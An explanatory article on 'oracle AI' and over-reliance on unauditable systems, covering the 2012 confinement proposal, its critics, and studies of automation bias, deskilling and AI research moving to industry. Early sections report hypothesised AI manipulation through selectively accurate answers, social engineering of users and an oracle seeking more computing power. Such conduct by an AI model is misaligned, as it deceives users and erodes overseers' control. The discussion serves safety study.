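# Oracle AI and the danger of trusting systems we cannot audit

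## What is an oracle AI?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only by answering questions. Philosophers at Oxford developed the idea in the 2000s and early 2010s as a safer way to build very capable machines. The word "oracle" has since spread to any computer whose answers people accept without checking, whatever its makers built it to do. In both cases, the worry is that users could not tell if the answers became unreliable.

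An imaginary hospital buys a program that reads each patient's record and recommends a discharge date. In the first year, the senior doctors also make their own estimates and compare them with the program's. The program does slightly better, so they stop comparing, and doctors who join later never learn to make the estimate unaided. In the sixth year, the supplier installs an update, and the program starts recommending that some heart patients go home a day too early. A few more of them die, but heart patients do sometimes die after going home, the extra deaths are thinly spread, and the screen looks the same as before. A statistician watching the death rate might eventually suspect something, but would then have to rule out a bad winter or sicker patients, and would have no independent estimates from doctors to compare with the program's.

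### The 2012 proposal

An oracle AI, by the standard definition in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were concerned with superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability. They saw no strong reason to treat the human level as a ceiling, and a system far above it would have great power to steer the future by goals that its makers might have got wrong. Solving that problem in general had turned out harder than expected. Building an oracle is a more modest aim. If the machine can only answer questions, people still decide whether to act on the answers.

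LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a discussion site devoted largely to AI risk, credits the name to Nick Bostrom. He was already defending the idea on a mailing list seven years earlier, though he said he had no settled opinion. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, reasoned that a goal like "Answer questions, within these limits" seemed easier to specify than "remake the world as humanity would want it". His example was to find the most accurate answer possible in five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. People could then ask about the consequences of various actions before taking any of them, which he thought better than launching a world-changing AI and hoping it turned out well.

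*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), a companion to the 2012 paper, added a political argument. Libertarians and communists would each want their own values in an AI that acted by itself, but they would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately, so there is far less to specify. The argument seems right for questions with one settled answer. It is weaker for advice, where two accurate replies can push the asker in different directions, and libertarians and communists would disagree about which to give.

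None of these writers thought that restricting a machine to answering questions made it safe. *Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that a machine could exist that only answered questions. According to LessWrong, he argued that very few of the beliefs a system could hold are correct, so a system that arrives at the correct ones must contain some process aimed at finding them. That process would work better with more computing power, which would give the oracle a reason to acquire it. Later designs try to remove motives of this kind. Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying in 2005, made the simpler objection that an oracle asked for a plan of action can reshape the world through the person who carries the plan out.

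Wilson's objection matters most when that person has stopped thinking about the plan. Armstrong came close to this point in his abstract, which lists three ways that even a confined oracle leaves people exposed: traps, social engineering (manipulating people into doing what the manipulator wants), and "simply becoming dependent". He wrote that an oracle could grow so important to the economy or to society that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". He said little more about dependence, and most of the paper deals with confining the machine and shaping its motives. Yet people could also come to depend on a system that has not escaped and is not superintelligent, such as the hospital's discharge program.

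### Three meanings of the word

Writers now use "oracle" for at least three things, and arguments about one of them often slide into claims about another.

An *oracle by design* fits the 2012 definition of an oracle, a system that can only answer questions. Its workings need not be mysterious, and people need not trust it. In an old-fashioned expert system for diagnosis, for example, physicians have written out a tree of yes-or-no questions, and the program follows the branches to a disease. The program can only give an answer, and a doctor can trace its path through the tree and order a blood test to check the diagnosis before treating anyone.

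An *oracle in science* is a black-box algorithm that accurately predicts what researchers observe. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, and by a black box they mean anything that turns inputs into outputs without indicating how the two connect. Their best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy but cannot directly provide a theory of how proteins fold.

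AlphaFold 2 also fits the 2012 definition, because it only gives answers. A hypothetical neural network that forecasts when a machine part in a factory will crack, and shuts the machine down by itself, would be an oracle only in the scientific sense. It is accurate and nobody can follow its workings, but it doesn't fit the 2012 definition because it acts. If the engineers then remove the part and look for the crack, they are not taking the forecast on trust either.

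*Oracle use* is the habit of accepting a system's answers without checking them. Suppose a man has an AI assistant that books his travel and sends his email. He asks it whether to leave his job, and does as it suggests. He is using it as an oracle, even though it was designed to act as well as answer questions, and nobody has shown that it predicts careers accurately. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studies this kind of reliance on ordinary chatbots for personal questions. It finds that the reliance is "not inevitable" and that its frequency varies with how the chatbot behaves.

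Oracle use differs from the attitude that Kaiser and colleagues call "oracular". Scientists with this attitude value accurate prediction over understanding and don't try to see inside the model, while others work on methods for explaining it. Kaiser and colleagues see a place for the oracular attitude. A model can find patterns in a mass of data that nobody would have spotted, much as a microscope shows things without explaining them, although the patterns are statistical associations and may not reflect a cause. A biologist with this attitude can still test every prediction in the laboratory, and so avoid using the model as an oracle.

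This habit got the hospital into trouble. Restricting the discharge program to recommendations would have changed nothing, because it already did nothing else.

### Two fears

Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave an often-repeated warning about this habit in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that if people grow accustomed to accepting an AI's answers without an explanation, "essentially treating it as an Oracle system", they would be unable to tell if it began to give wrong or manipulative ones. Most of the paper argues that advanced AI could not explain some of its decisions both accurately and understandably. The warning is the last sentence of the conclusions, where he presents it as a consequence and does not defend it separately.

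The sentence is too strong, because people can find out that an answer is wrong without having an explanation for it. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather without knowing meteorology. The warning holds only where people have no explanation and also do not or cannot check the answer.

An oracle's answers can also be manipulative without being wrong. A wrong answer conflicts with some fact, so somebody could in principle discover the error. But a system that gives only accurate answers can still choose which accurate answer to give, and Armstrong noted that an oracle could push human development in a particular direction through the content of its answers. Checking those answers one at a time would not reveal the manipulation.

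In *Intellectual Debt*, Harvard law professor Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for what accumulates when people use answers that work without knowing why they work. He shares the concern about undetected faults, but he also worries about a machine that is right year after year, so that people cannot help going back to it. He thinks society's shift from basic science towards applied technology is bringing such an oracle closer, one that people trust whether or not they can audit it.

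Zittrain's fear is about the hospital's first five years, when the program is better than the doctors and they give up their own judgement for what look like good reasons. Yampolskiy's is about the sixth year, when the update comes. The good years make the bad one hard to see, since a program that made obvious mistakes every week would have kept the doctors alert. But Zittrain's fear would have been justified even if the update had never come, because the hospital would still have ended up with doctors who could not work without the program or explain why its advice was good.

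### Verifying, explaining, auditing

People who want AI to be "accountable" or "transparent" may be asking for any of three things, and a system can provide one without the others. Yampolskiy's example of a loan decision shows the difference. Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a loan, and the bank's neural network takes in a hundred facts about her and returns a refusal.

**Verification** means establishing that this particular answer is correct. The refusal is correct if she would have failed to repay. Neither she nor the bank can verify this on the day she gets the letter, and the bank will never find out, because it did not lend her the money. It can verify its approvals by waiting to see who repays. To verify refusals, it would have to lend to some of the people the network turned down, perhaps a few at random, and accept the losses.

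**Explanation** means describing how the system reached the answer. The bank might tell her that the main factors were her irregular income and her credit card balance. Yampolskiy points out that the other 98 facts contributed too, and that a decision based on the top two alone might have gone the other way. The bank could instead give her all hundred facts with every number the network applied to them, which would be accurate but useless to her.

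Even a faithful explanation would not show that the refusal was right. "The network marked you down for moving house twice" could accurately describe the calculation and still be a poor reason for refusing a loan. The network may also be right about her for reasons that nobody can put into words.

An **audit** is an examination of the system by someone other than its users (here, the bank's lending staff) to establish whether and where it can be trusted. An outside examiner might run the network on ten thousand old loans that weren't used to build it, and compare its scores with what the borrowers did. If the scores were reliable for people on a salary but poor for the self-employed, the plumber would have good reason to doubt her refusal, although the audit wouldn't have shown that it was mistaken.

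An audit can also reveal manipulation that no single case would show. If the network refuses one borrower an ordinary loan and offers her the bank's more expensive one, that looks like a judgement about her. An audit might find that it does the same to thousands of people who would have repaid the ordinary loan, which suggests a policy. But an audit covers only the version the examiner saw, so if the bank replaces the network in June, a report from March no longer describes the system in use.

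### Why the builders cannot read off the reasons

The bank cannot find out why the network refused her just by asking the people who built it. They have all of the code, but the code contains very little of what determines the answer.

A neural network is a very long arithmetical formula. The plumber's hundred facts go in as numbers: her income, her years at the same address and so on. The first layer of the network might have 200 units. Each unit multiplies every one of the hundred numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total on if it is above zero. Otherwise it passes on zero. In symbols, with x for the facts, w for the weights and b for the constant:

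output of one unit = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b)

A second layer of 200 units does the same to the 200 outputs of the first layer, and a final unit combines the results into one score. The bank lends if the score is high enough. This toy network has 100 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 60,200 weights, while the networks Yampolskiy was writing about in 2019 had billions.

Training sets the network's weights, so nobody chooses them. The builders start with random weights and pick records of past borrowers to feed in. For each borrower, a standard procedure written by the builders compares the network's score with what happened and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The builders stop after many rounds, when the scores fit the records well.

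They can print out all 60,200 weights, but none of them stands for "steady income" or "moves house too often". The effect of moving house on the score depends on the other 99 facts, because those help determine which units pass on zero. The network uses the same weights for every applicant, and no portion of them holds the plumber's case. Yampolskiy says that a complete and exact report of the decision would just be a copy of the network. He adds that someone could convert the network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but still not understand. The expert system is different because the physicians wrote its tree themselves. Armstrong had similarly said of AI that learns from human feedback that knowing the code doesn't help people who do not understand it. An *opaque system* is therefore one in which people cannot follow the route from question to answer, even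 if they can see the code.

Not all ignorance of this kind matters. In an example Kaiser and colleagues take from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, a computer can calculate a factorial (such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) in more than one way, and a scientist who needs the result has no reason to care which way the program uses. Sullivan argues that the problem with opaque models is a lack of evidence that the connections they draw between inputs and outputs hold in the world, not their mathematical complexity. If she is right, the bank doesn't need to follow the network's sixty thousand multiplications. Its problem is that it doesn't know whether the pattern the network found in past borrowers' records has anything to do with whether this plumber pays her debts.

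## Do people accept AI answers without checking them?

People often accept AI answers without checking them, but how often depends on the question and on what they stand to lose. The bank in the loan example could at least wait to see which borrowers repaid. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has nothing to check the reply against, so studies of questions like hers can mostly only look at what people ask for. When a question has a right answer, researchers can give people a wrong one and count how many accept it.

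### Personal questions

*LLMs as Oracles*, which Myra Cheng, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues published in September 2026, divides subjective personal questions into four tasks. In each, the user can ask the chatbot to judge for her, as an oracle, or to help her reach her own judgement.

| The user wants to | Oracle role | Non-oracle counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| understand herself or someone else | *Interpreter*: decides whether a friend's text means she is upset | *Contextualizer*: lists several ways to read the text |
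| judge whether something is right | *Evaluator*: rules on whether a manager's criticism was unfair | *Deliberator*: sets out what might make it fair or unfair |
| choose what to do | *Decision-maker*: picks the user's fitness goals | *Strategist*: suggests ways of choosing them |
| write something | *Ghost-writer*: decides what an email should say and writes it | *Editor*: tightens an email the user has drafted |

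The researchers had a language model sort users' messages into these eight roles or into none of them. Its labels matched those of two human annotators about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other. The first batch was 68,000 public prompts. About 60,000 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and the rest came from ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection of conversations that 1,058 people had with various chatbots. Most prompts fitted none of the roles. Users wanted a verdict in over 90% of the requests to interpret or judge something, while requests about what to do or write split roughly evenly. Part of that 90% may just reflect how people talk, since few of us would ask even a friend to list the considerations for interpreting a boss's remark.

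Public collections don't represent ordinary users well, so the researchers also built a tool that let people upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Fifty-two people in the United States who regularly used chatbots for personal matters donated 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

The evidence that oracle use has grown comes mostly from these histories. Among the donors' personal questions, the share that put the chatbot in an oracle role climbed steadily (a correlation of 0.80 with time). As a share of all their messages, oracle use rose from 7.3% in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest, but that rise is not statistically significant. The 7.3% is also very unreliable, because it represents six of only 82 messages, sent by three people. WildChat adds little evidence, because it ends in May 2024 and only the interpreter role grew significantly as a share of all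 its prompts. Chatbots also changed over these years, and the study can't fully separate the effect of those changes from changes in the people using them. Even so, people are probably handing over more of their personal judgements than in 2023, but I would not put a number on the increase.

Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that donors asked the chatbot for a decision in a message about work or study rose by about 35% a year, while the odds that they asked for ghost-writing fell by 20%. In messages about relationships, requests for a judgement rose, but requests for decisions did not.

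In ThoughtTrace, people under 34 asked for verdicts significantly more often than people over 34. Among the donors, the oracle share also fell with age, by about 2 percentage points per standard deviation, but the margin of error just includes zero.

The donors misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing any analysis, they ranked the ways they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked decision-making fourth, though it was first, and deliberation second, though it was second to last. One wrote afterwards that they knew it was a lot, "but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to rely on it less as an oracle.

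In an experiment with 520 people, each participant discussed a decision with a partner, such as whether to ask for a raise. Some knew the partner was an AI, while the others thought it was another participant but were talking to a language model playing a human. The first group put the partner in an oracle role in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for the second. Much of this gap may come from how the two kinds of partner answered, rather than from people deferring more to machines, because the rates were similar in the first messages (29.7% and 26.4%), which participants wrote before the partner had replied.

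The other dataset suggests that a chatbot's behaviour does matter. For three weeks, 1,015 people talked regularly to one of three chatbots. One was sycophantic and sided with them, one argued back, and one did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the argumentative one and 4.4% to the third. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, because the argumentative chatbot, which also took sides, drew just as large a share of these requests.

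People also slightly prefer replies that give a verdict. The researchers retrained four small models to leave the judgement to the user, then showed people replies from before and after the retraining side by side. When asked which they preferred, one group chose the new reply 46% of the time. Another group, asked which they would want if they meant to think the matter through themselves, chose it 53% of the time.

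None of this evidence measures whether people follow the AI's advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit his job may read the answer, notice that he is disappointed, and do the opposite. The closest evidence comes from the 520-person experiment, in which participants who sent at least one oracle message shifted their view of the decision more than the others did, but they may have been more open to persuasion from the start. No one can say how often the advice was wrong, because these questions have no ground truth.

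### When the advice is wrong

The tendency to follow a machine over one's own evidence, which psychologists call *automation bias*, is much older than chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people accept AI answers without checking them, using a chatbot and seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. A classic puzzle of this type asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot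 give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When its advice was wrong, those who consulted it followed the advice 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The 14-point drop is an average that includes puzzles where people never opened the chat. If wrong advice affected only the people who saw it, it reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 for every 100 consultations that gave wrong advice. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% against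 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Participants had little reason to care about these puzzles, so Shaw and Nave ran a third experiment, with 450 people, in which some had an incentive to answer correctly. This group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted right advice slightly more often. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They still scored only 45.5% when the advice was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without the chatbot.

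Doctors have expertise and are trained to care whether an answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with the AI than without it.

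The dangerous cases are the 48 in which a physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These physicians were checking the AI's answers, but their checking misled them. The numbers are small, and since the physicians decided what counted as support, some may have found a source convincing because they were already starting to accept the AI's answer.

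How common over-reliance looks also depends on what the researcher divides by. Across all 736 decisions by Chanda and colleagues' physicians, only 23 (about 3%) went from right to wrong after the AI's answer appeared. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Right advice led them to correct only 29 wrong judgements, so on this measure the AI did more harm than good. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI answers misled pathologists in just 0.2% of observations. Such a low figure may mean that the experts were vigilant, or only that the AI seldom gave them a wrong answer to adopt. The share of all decisions is the right number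 for a hospital deciding whether to buy a program, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the program got worse.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

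The problem may not be specific to machines, since people also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment from the same paper, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. With an AI, though, the same system may be advising every doctor in a hospital.

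### Too little trust

People also sometimes reject AI answers they should accept. Shaw and Nave cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues on people who avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes the same reluctance in specialists who examine the bowel with a camera, especially after the software has mislabelled a growth or sounded too many alarms. One visible mistake is weak evidence about a system that has handled thousands of cases, and a doctor who ignores the system from then on may do worse than one who follows it. When Chanda's physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer only 64.3% of the time.

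Every system errs sooner or later, but algorithm aversion can limit people's use of an oracle only if they notice the errors. People in the third puzzle experiment became more selective when they were told after each answer whether it was right, feedback that people don't usually get in everyday life. A system that rarely errs, or errs in ways that look like bad luck, also gives its users little reason to lose faith in it.

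### When it makes sense not to check

Following an AI without checking its answers can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", because a system may be better than the person using it. In two randomised trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, doctors working with an AI showed no clear advantage over the AI working alone, so the doctors' checking may have added little for the time it took.

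An AI's answer is worth checking when the check costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. Suppose a shopkeeper uses a chatbot to sort her invoices into tax categories. Checking one takes six minutes, which she values at £3. The chatbot gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs £50 to put right. An unchecked invoice costs her £1 on average (2% of £50), so it isn't worth spending £3 to check it. Now suppose she asks the chatbot whether a shipment needs an export licence, where a mistake would mean a £20,000 fine. If it is wrong 2% of the time here too, an unchecked answer costs £400 on average, and she should check it even if that takes all afternoon.

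In general, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check would catch the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. The shopkeeper's sums assumed that her checks catch everything (d = 1). If they caught only half of the mistakes, they would be worth half as much. A physician who reads a source as supporting a wrong answer has made a check that is worth less than nothing.

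The shopkeeper can know that the chatbot's error rate, p, is 2% only because somebody once checked many of its answers. If an update raises p to 10%, an unchecked invoice costs her £5 on average, so she ought to check every one. But she has no way of knowing this while she follows her old policy of not checking, which was sensible when the rate was 2%.

She could spot-check one invoice in 20, at a cost of 15p per invoice. At a 10% error rate, she would need ten checks on average to find the first mistake, which means 200 invoices. By then about 20 would be wrong, at a cost of around £1,000. One mistake wouldn't prove much either, since she expected a few anyway. Besides catching individual errors, spot checks keep p up to date, but they are slow when errors are uncommon. Checking the first hundred invoices after each update would be quicker, if the supplier tells her about the update.

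The shopkeeper bears the losses from her own mistakes, but *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint without peer review, argues that the person who uses the AI often doesn't. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief saves an hour, and the judge has to discover that the cases in it don't exist. *AI debt* is the preprint's term for the accumulated obligation to repair work that people produced faster than they validated it. Judges, teachers, managers and colleagues are among those it lists as doing the repairs. Zittrain's intellectual debt is different, since it can build up even when every answer is right. In the formula, L is close to zero for the sender and large for the recipient, so not checking can be rational for the sender and bad for everyone taken together. The argument seems sound to me, although how much work moves this way still needs to be measured. It also suggests a remedy, making the sender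 bear the loss.

### Losing the ability to check

Checking can also become harder over time if people who rely on a system forget how to do the work without it. The doctors in the imaginary hospital lost that ability in five years. It is still unsettled whether this happens to real doctors. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves a camera through the bowel.

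In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced. If the software caused the drop, routine use reduced their detection rate without AI by about a fifth within three months.

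AI may not have caused the drop in detection. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may have been falling for some other reason. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill among doctors.

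A later Norwegian trial did not find this effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the software and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference chance could easily explain. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for which doctor performed each procedure, their rates in the first and last phases were practically the same.

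This study is better evidence than the Polish one in one respect, because the same doctors worked through a planned sequence of phases. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. However, the software had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

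The hospital's later recruits raise a harder problem, since they never learned to work unaided. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that outside aids do not in themselves harm skill, and that the risk comes from delegating without any structure that keeps people exercising judgement. They offer no data, but a Polish study fits their view, though it included only six doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on measures of quality when working independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. If the result holds up, the software taught them what to look for by marking a spot on the screen that they could examine for themselves, and they would have learned much less from a program that only displayed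 "adenoma present".

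## Why does reliance grow as research moves from theory to application?

Zittrain thinks AI is drawing research away from explaining things and towards producing answers that work, and he worries about the answers nobody has explained. A doctor who has lost a skill can relearn it from a colleague or a textbook, but only if somebody once worked out what to teach. As explanations become scarcer, people have less to check the machine's answers against, and they come to rely on it because they have no other way to judge.

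### Answers first, explanations later

Zittrain begins with modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and whose package leaflet lists its mechanism as unknown. Regulators approved it anyway, because drug companies have long found medicines by trial and error. They give a new substance to mice, see whether the mice improve without obvious harm, and move on to trials in people, all without needing a theory of how the substance works. Researchers sometimes work out the mechanism later. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, although pharmacologists had an important part of it by the 1970s. The explanation then gave researchers leads for better painkillers.

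The term "intellectual debt" is based on *technical debt*, which programmers take on when they patch software in a hurry and make it harder to change later. In 2012, for example, the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payments software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. The trouble lasted for days while engineers tried to work out what had happened, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't post bail. With intellectual debt, people put off understanding how a system works, sometimes for ever.

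Drug companies were unusual in working this way. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold normally starts from mechanics. Machine learning lets anyone with enough past examples skip the theory in almost any field. Zittrain mentions a system that predicts, better than the best physicians can, which patients with high blood pressure in the lungs will survive another year. In the 2019 version of his essay, he compared such answers to those of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, "except they appear to be consistently right".

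A hospital could compare all of an AI system's survival predictions with what happened to the patients and still not know why the predictions come true.

### Strange inputs and tangled systems

One danger of relying on a system without understanding how it works is that nobody can predict how it will behave in unusual situations. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image recogniser classified it with certainty as guacamole. They then painted a 3D-printed turtle that still looked like a turtle to people, but the recogniser classified it as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain argues that a system with some theory of what a cat is, including its ears and whiskers, would be harder to fool, or would at least make mistakes that people could anticipate. Researchers have fooled skin-lesion classifiers in the same way, and he points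 out that insurance payments could motivate somebody to do this in practice. These tricks are several years old, and newer systems may resist them. But nobody could have inferred from the recogniser's high accuracy on ordinary photographs that the tricks would work.

Systems can also go wrong together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two Amazon sellers were offering an ordinary used book about fly genetics for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. He watched the prices for a while and worked out the rules. Each day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.27059 times the first's. One full round therefore multiplied the price by

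0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Each rule made sense on its own. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, while the other probably had no copy and planned to buy the rival's if anyone ordered one.

As Zittrain concedes, neither seller needed machine learning for this, so the case doesn't show that unexplained answers cause such accidents. It does show that an explanation helps people diagnose them afterwards. Eisen could work out the problem from outside with some arithmetic because the pricing rules were simple. If two neural networks had set the prices, each using the other's output, he would have seen the same absurd numbers but had no rule to recover.

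Zittrain makes a similar point about medicines. He writes that as unexplained drugs multiply, the number of tests needed to catch bad interactions grows exponentially. That is true if combinations of every size matter, not just pairs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs but 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty make 190 pairs but over a million combinations. Nobody runs that many trials, so companies sell the drugs and doctors find out afterward which ones clash. A pharmacologist who knew how each drug worked could rule out most combinations without testing them, and would know which few to worry about.

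### From basic science to applied technology

Zittrain thinks the most profound danger is that intellectual debt may be part of a larger shift from basic science, which tries to find out how things work, to applied technology, which tries to make something that does a job.

Unlike particle accelerators, machine learning is as easy for companies to adopt as it is for universities. Companies such as Google and Facebook are also more likely than a university laboratory to have the data needed for good predictions. And a company may be satisfied with an answer that has no theory behind it. A phone company whose model predicts which customers are about to leave can profit from sending them a discount without knowing why they are unhappy. It need not publish the model or tell anyone that it has one. So companies come to rely on more and more unexplained answers, out of sight of the academics who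 would most like to explain them.

Academics then lose the incentive to explain their models as well as the means. If public funding goes to research that produces answers, a scientist who wants a grant has a reason to train another model instead of explaining the last one. Zittrain quotes a protein-folding researcher who complained that conceptual papers carried far less prestige in his field than papers with very large data sets. In a magazine version of the essay, quoted in Telecare Aware's *Are AI's unknown workings–fed by humans–creating intellectual debt we can't pay off?*, Zittrain also predicted that people might come to see theoreticians as "extraneous, superfluous, and hopelessly behind the times", and to value skill at building models of a subject above knowledge of the subject.

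Suppose a water company has a model that predicts which pipes will burst. An engineer who understands corrosion looks at this week's list, notices that it is mostly new plastic pipes, and sends someone to dig one up. Her knowledge gives the company a cheap check with a fair chance of catching a mistake. But the model usually predicts better than she does, so when she retires the company doesn't replace her. If every water company does the same, and universities close their corrosion courses because grants now go to people who build better models, there will be nobody left to hire who can make that check. The company then depends on the model completely, although nobody there decided to trust it more.

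Even the most sceptical staff at the water company would have no evidence of their own to check the system's answers against. Their reliance on it is therefore not due to automation bias, which would involve ignoring such evidence.

More speculatively, Zittrain suggests that as companies use models for more decisions, the world becomes harder to make sense of without one. He imagines home insurance premiums that change by the hour, so that people need their own AI to know that today is a good day to stay in, and job applicants who ask an AI what colour to wear for the employer's AI. In both cases, people would be relying on one opaque system to cope with another.

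### Who does AI research now?

The first step of Zittrain's argument is that companies would hold the data and the tools, and this has happened to a greater extent than he claimed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, counts 95 notable AI models for 2025, using a hand-picked list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies produced 87 of them, while universities produced one alone and five jointly with companies.

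Money explains much of this. According to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 stood at $650 billion in March. The companies have since raised their spending plans. This weakens the comparison with particle accelerators but strengthens the argument, because the most advanced AI is now rather like an accelerator that only companies can afford to build.

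AI researchers have moved to the companies that have the machines. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, and most of the increase came from young researchers joining large, old companies. The paper dates the acceleration in departures from universities to around 2017, when another paper introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

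| | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, worldwide, 2025 | 87 of 95 | 1 of 95 |
| AI publications, worldwide, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| AI researchers, United States, 2019 | 68% | 32% |
| Earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers, United States, 2021 (in 2015 dollars) | $1.94 million | $392,000 |

People who left for good published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The patents rose from a low base, and these people became only 6 percentage points more likely to patent anything in a given year, while becoming 30 points less likely to publish anything. The missing papers matter more here because patents are public, and much of what these people learn after they move seems to appear in neither papers nor patents. Some of them may have published less because they became managers.

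Universities struggle to keep researchers whose work gets noticed. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Because the two groups were otherwise similar, it is fairly likely that publication itself caused the increase, so publishing good research openly is partly how academics get hired to do private research. Both studies of researchers' careers end around 2020, and pay has become more extreme since then. Schneier on Security mentions a report that Meta offered one researcher, the co-founder of a start-up, $250 million over four years.

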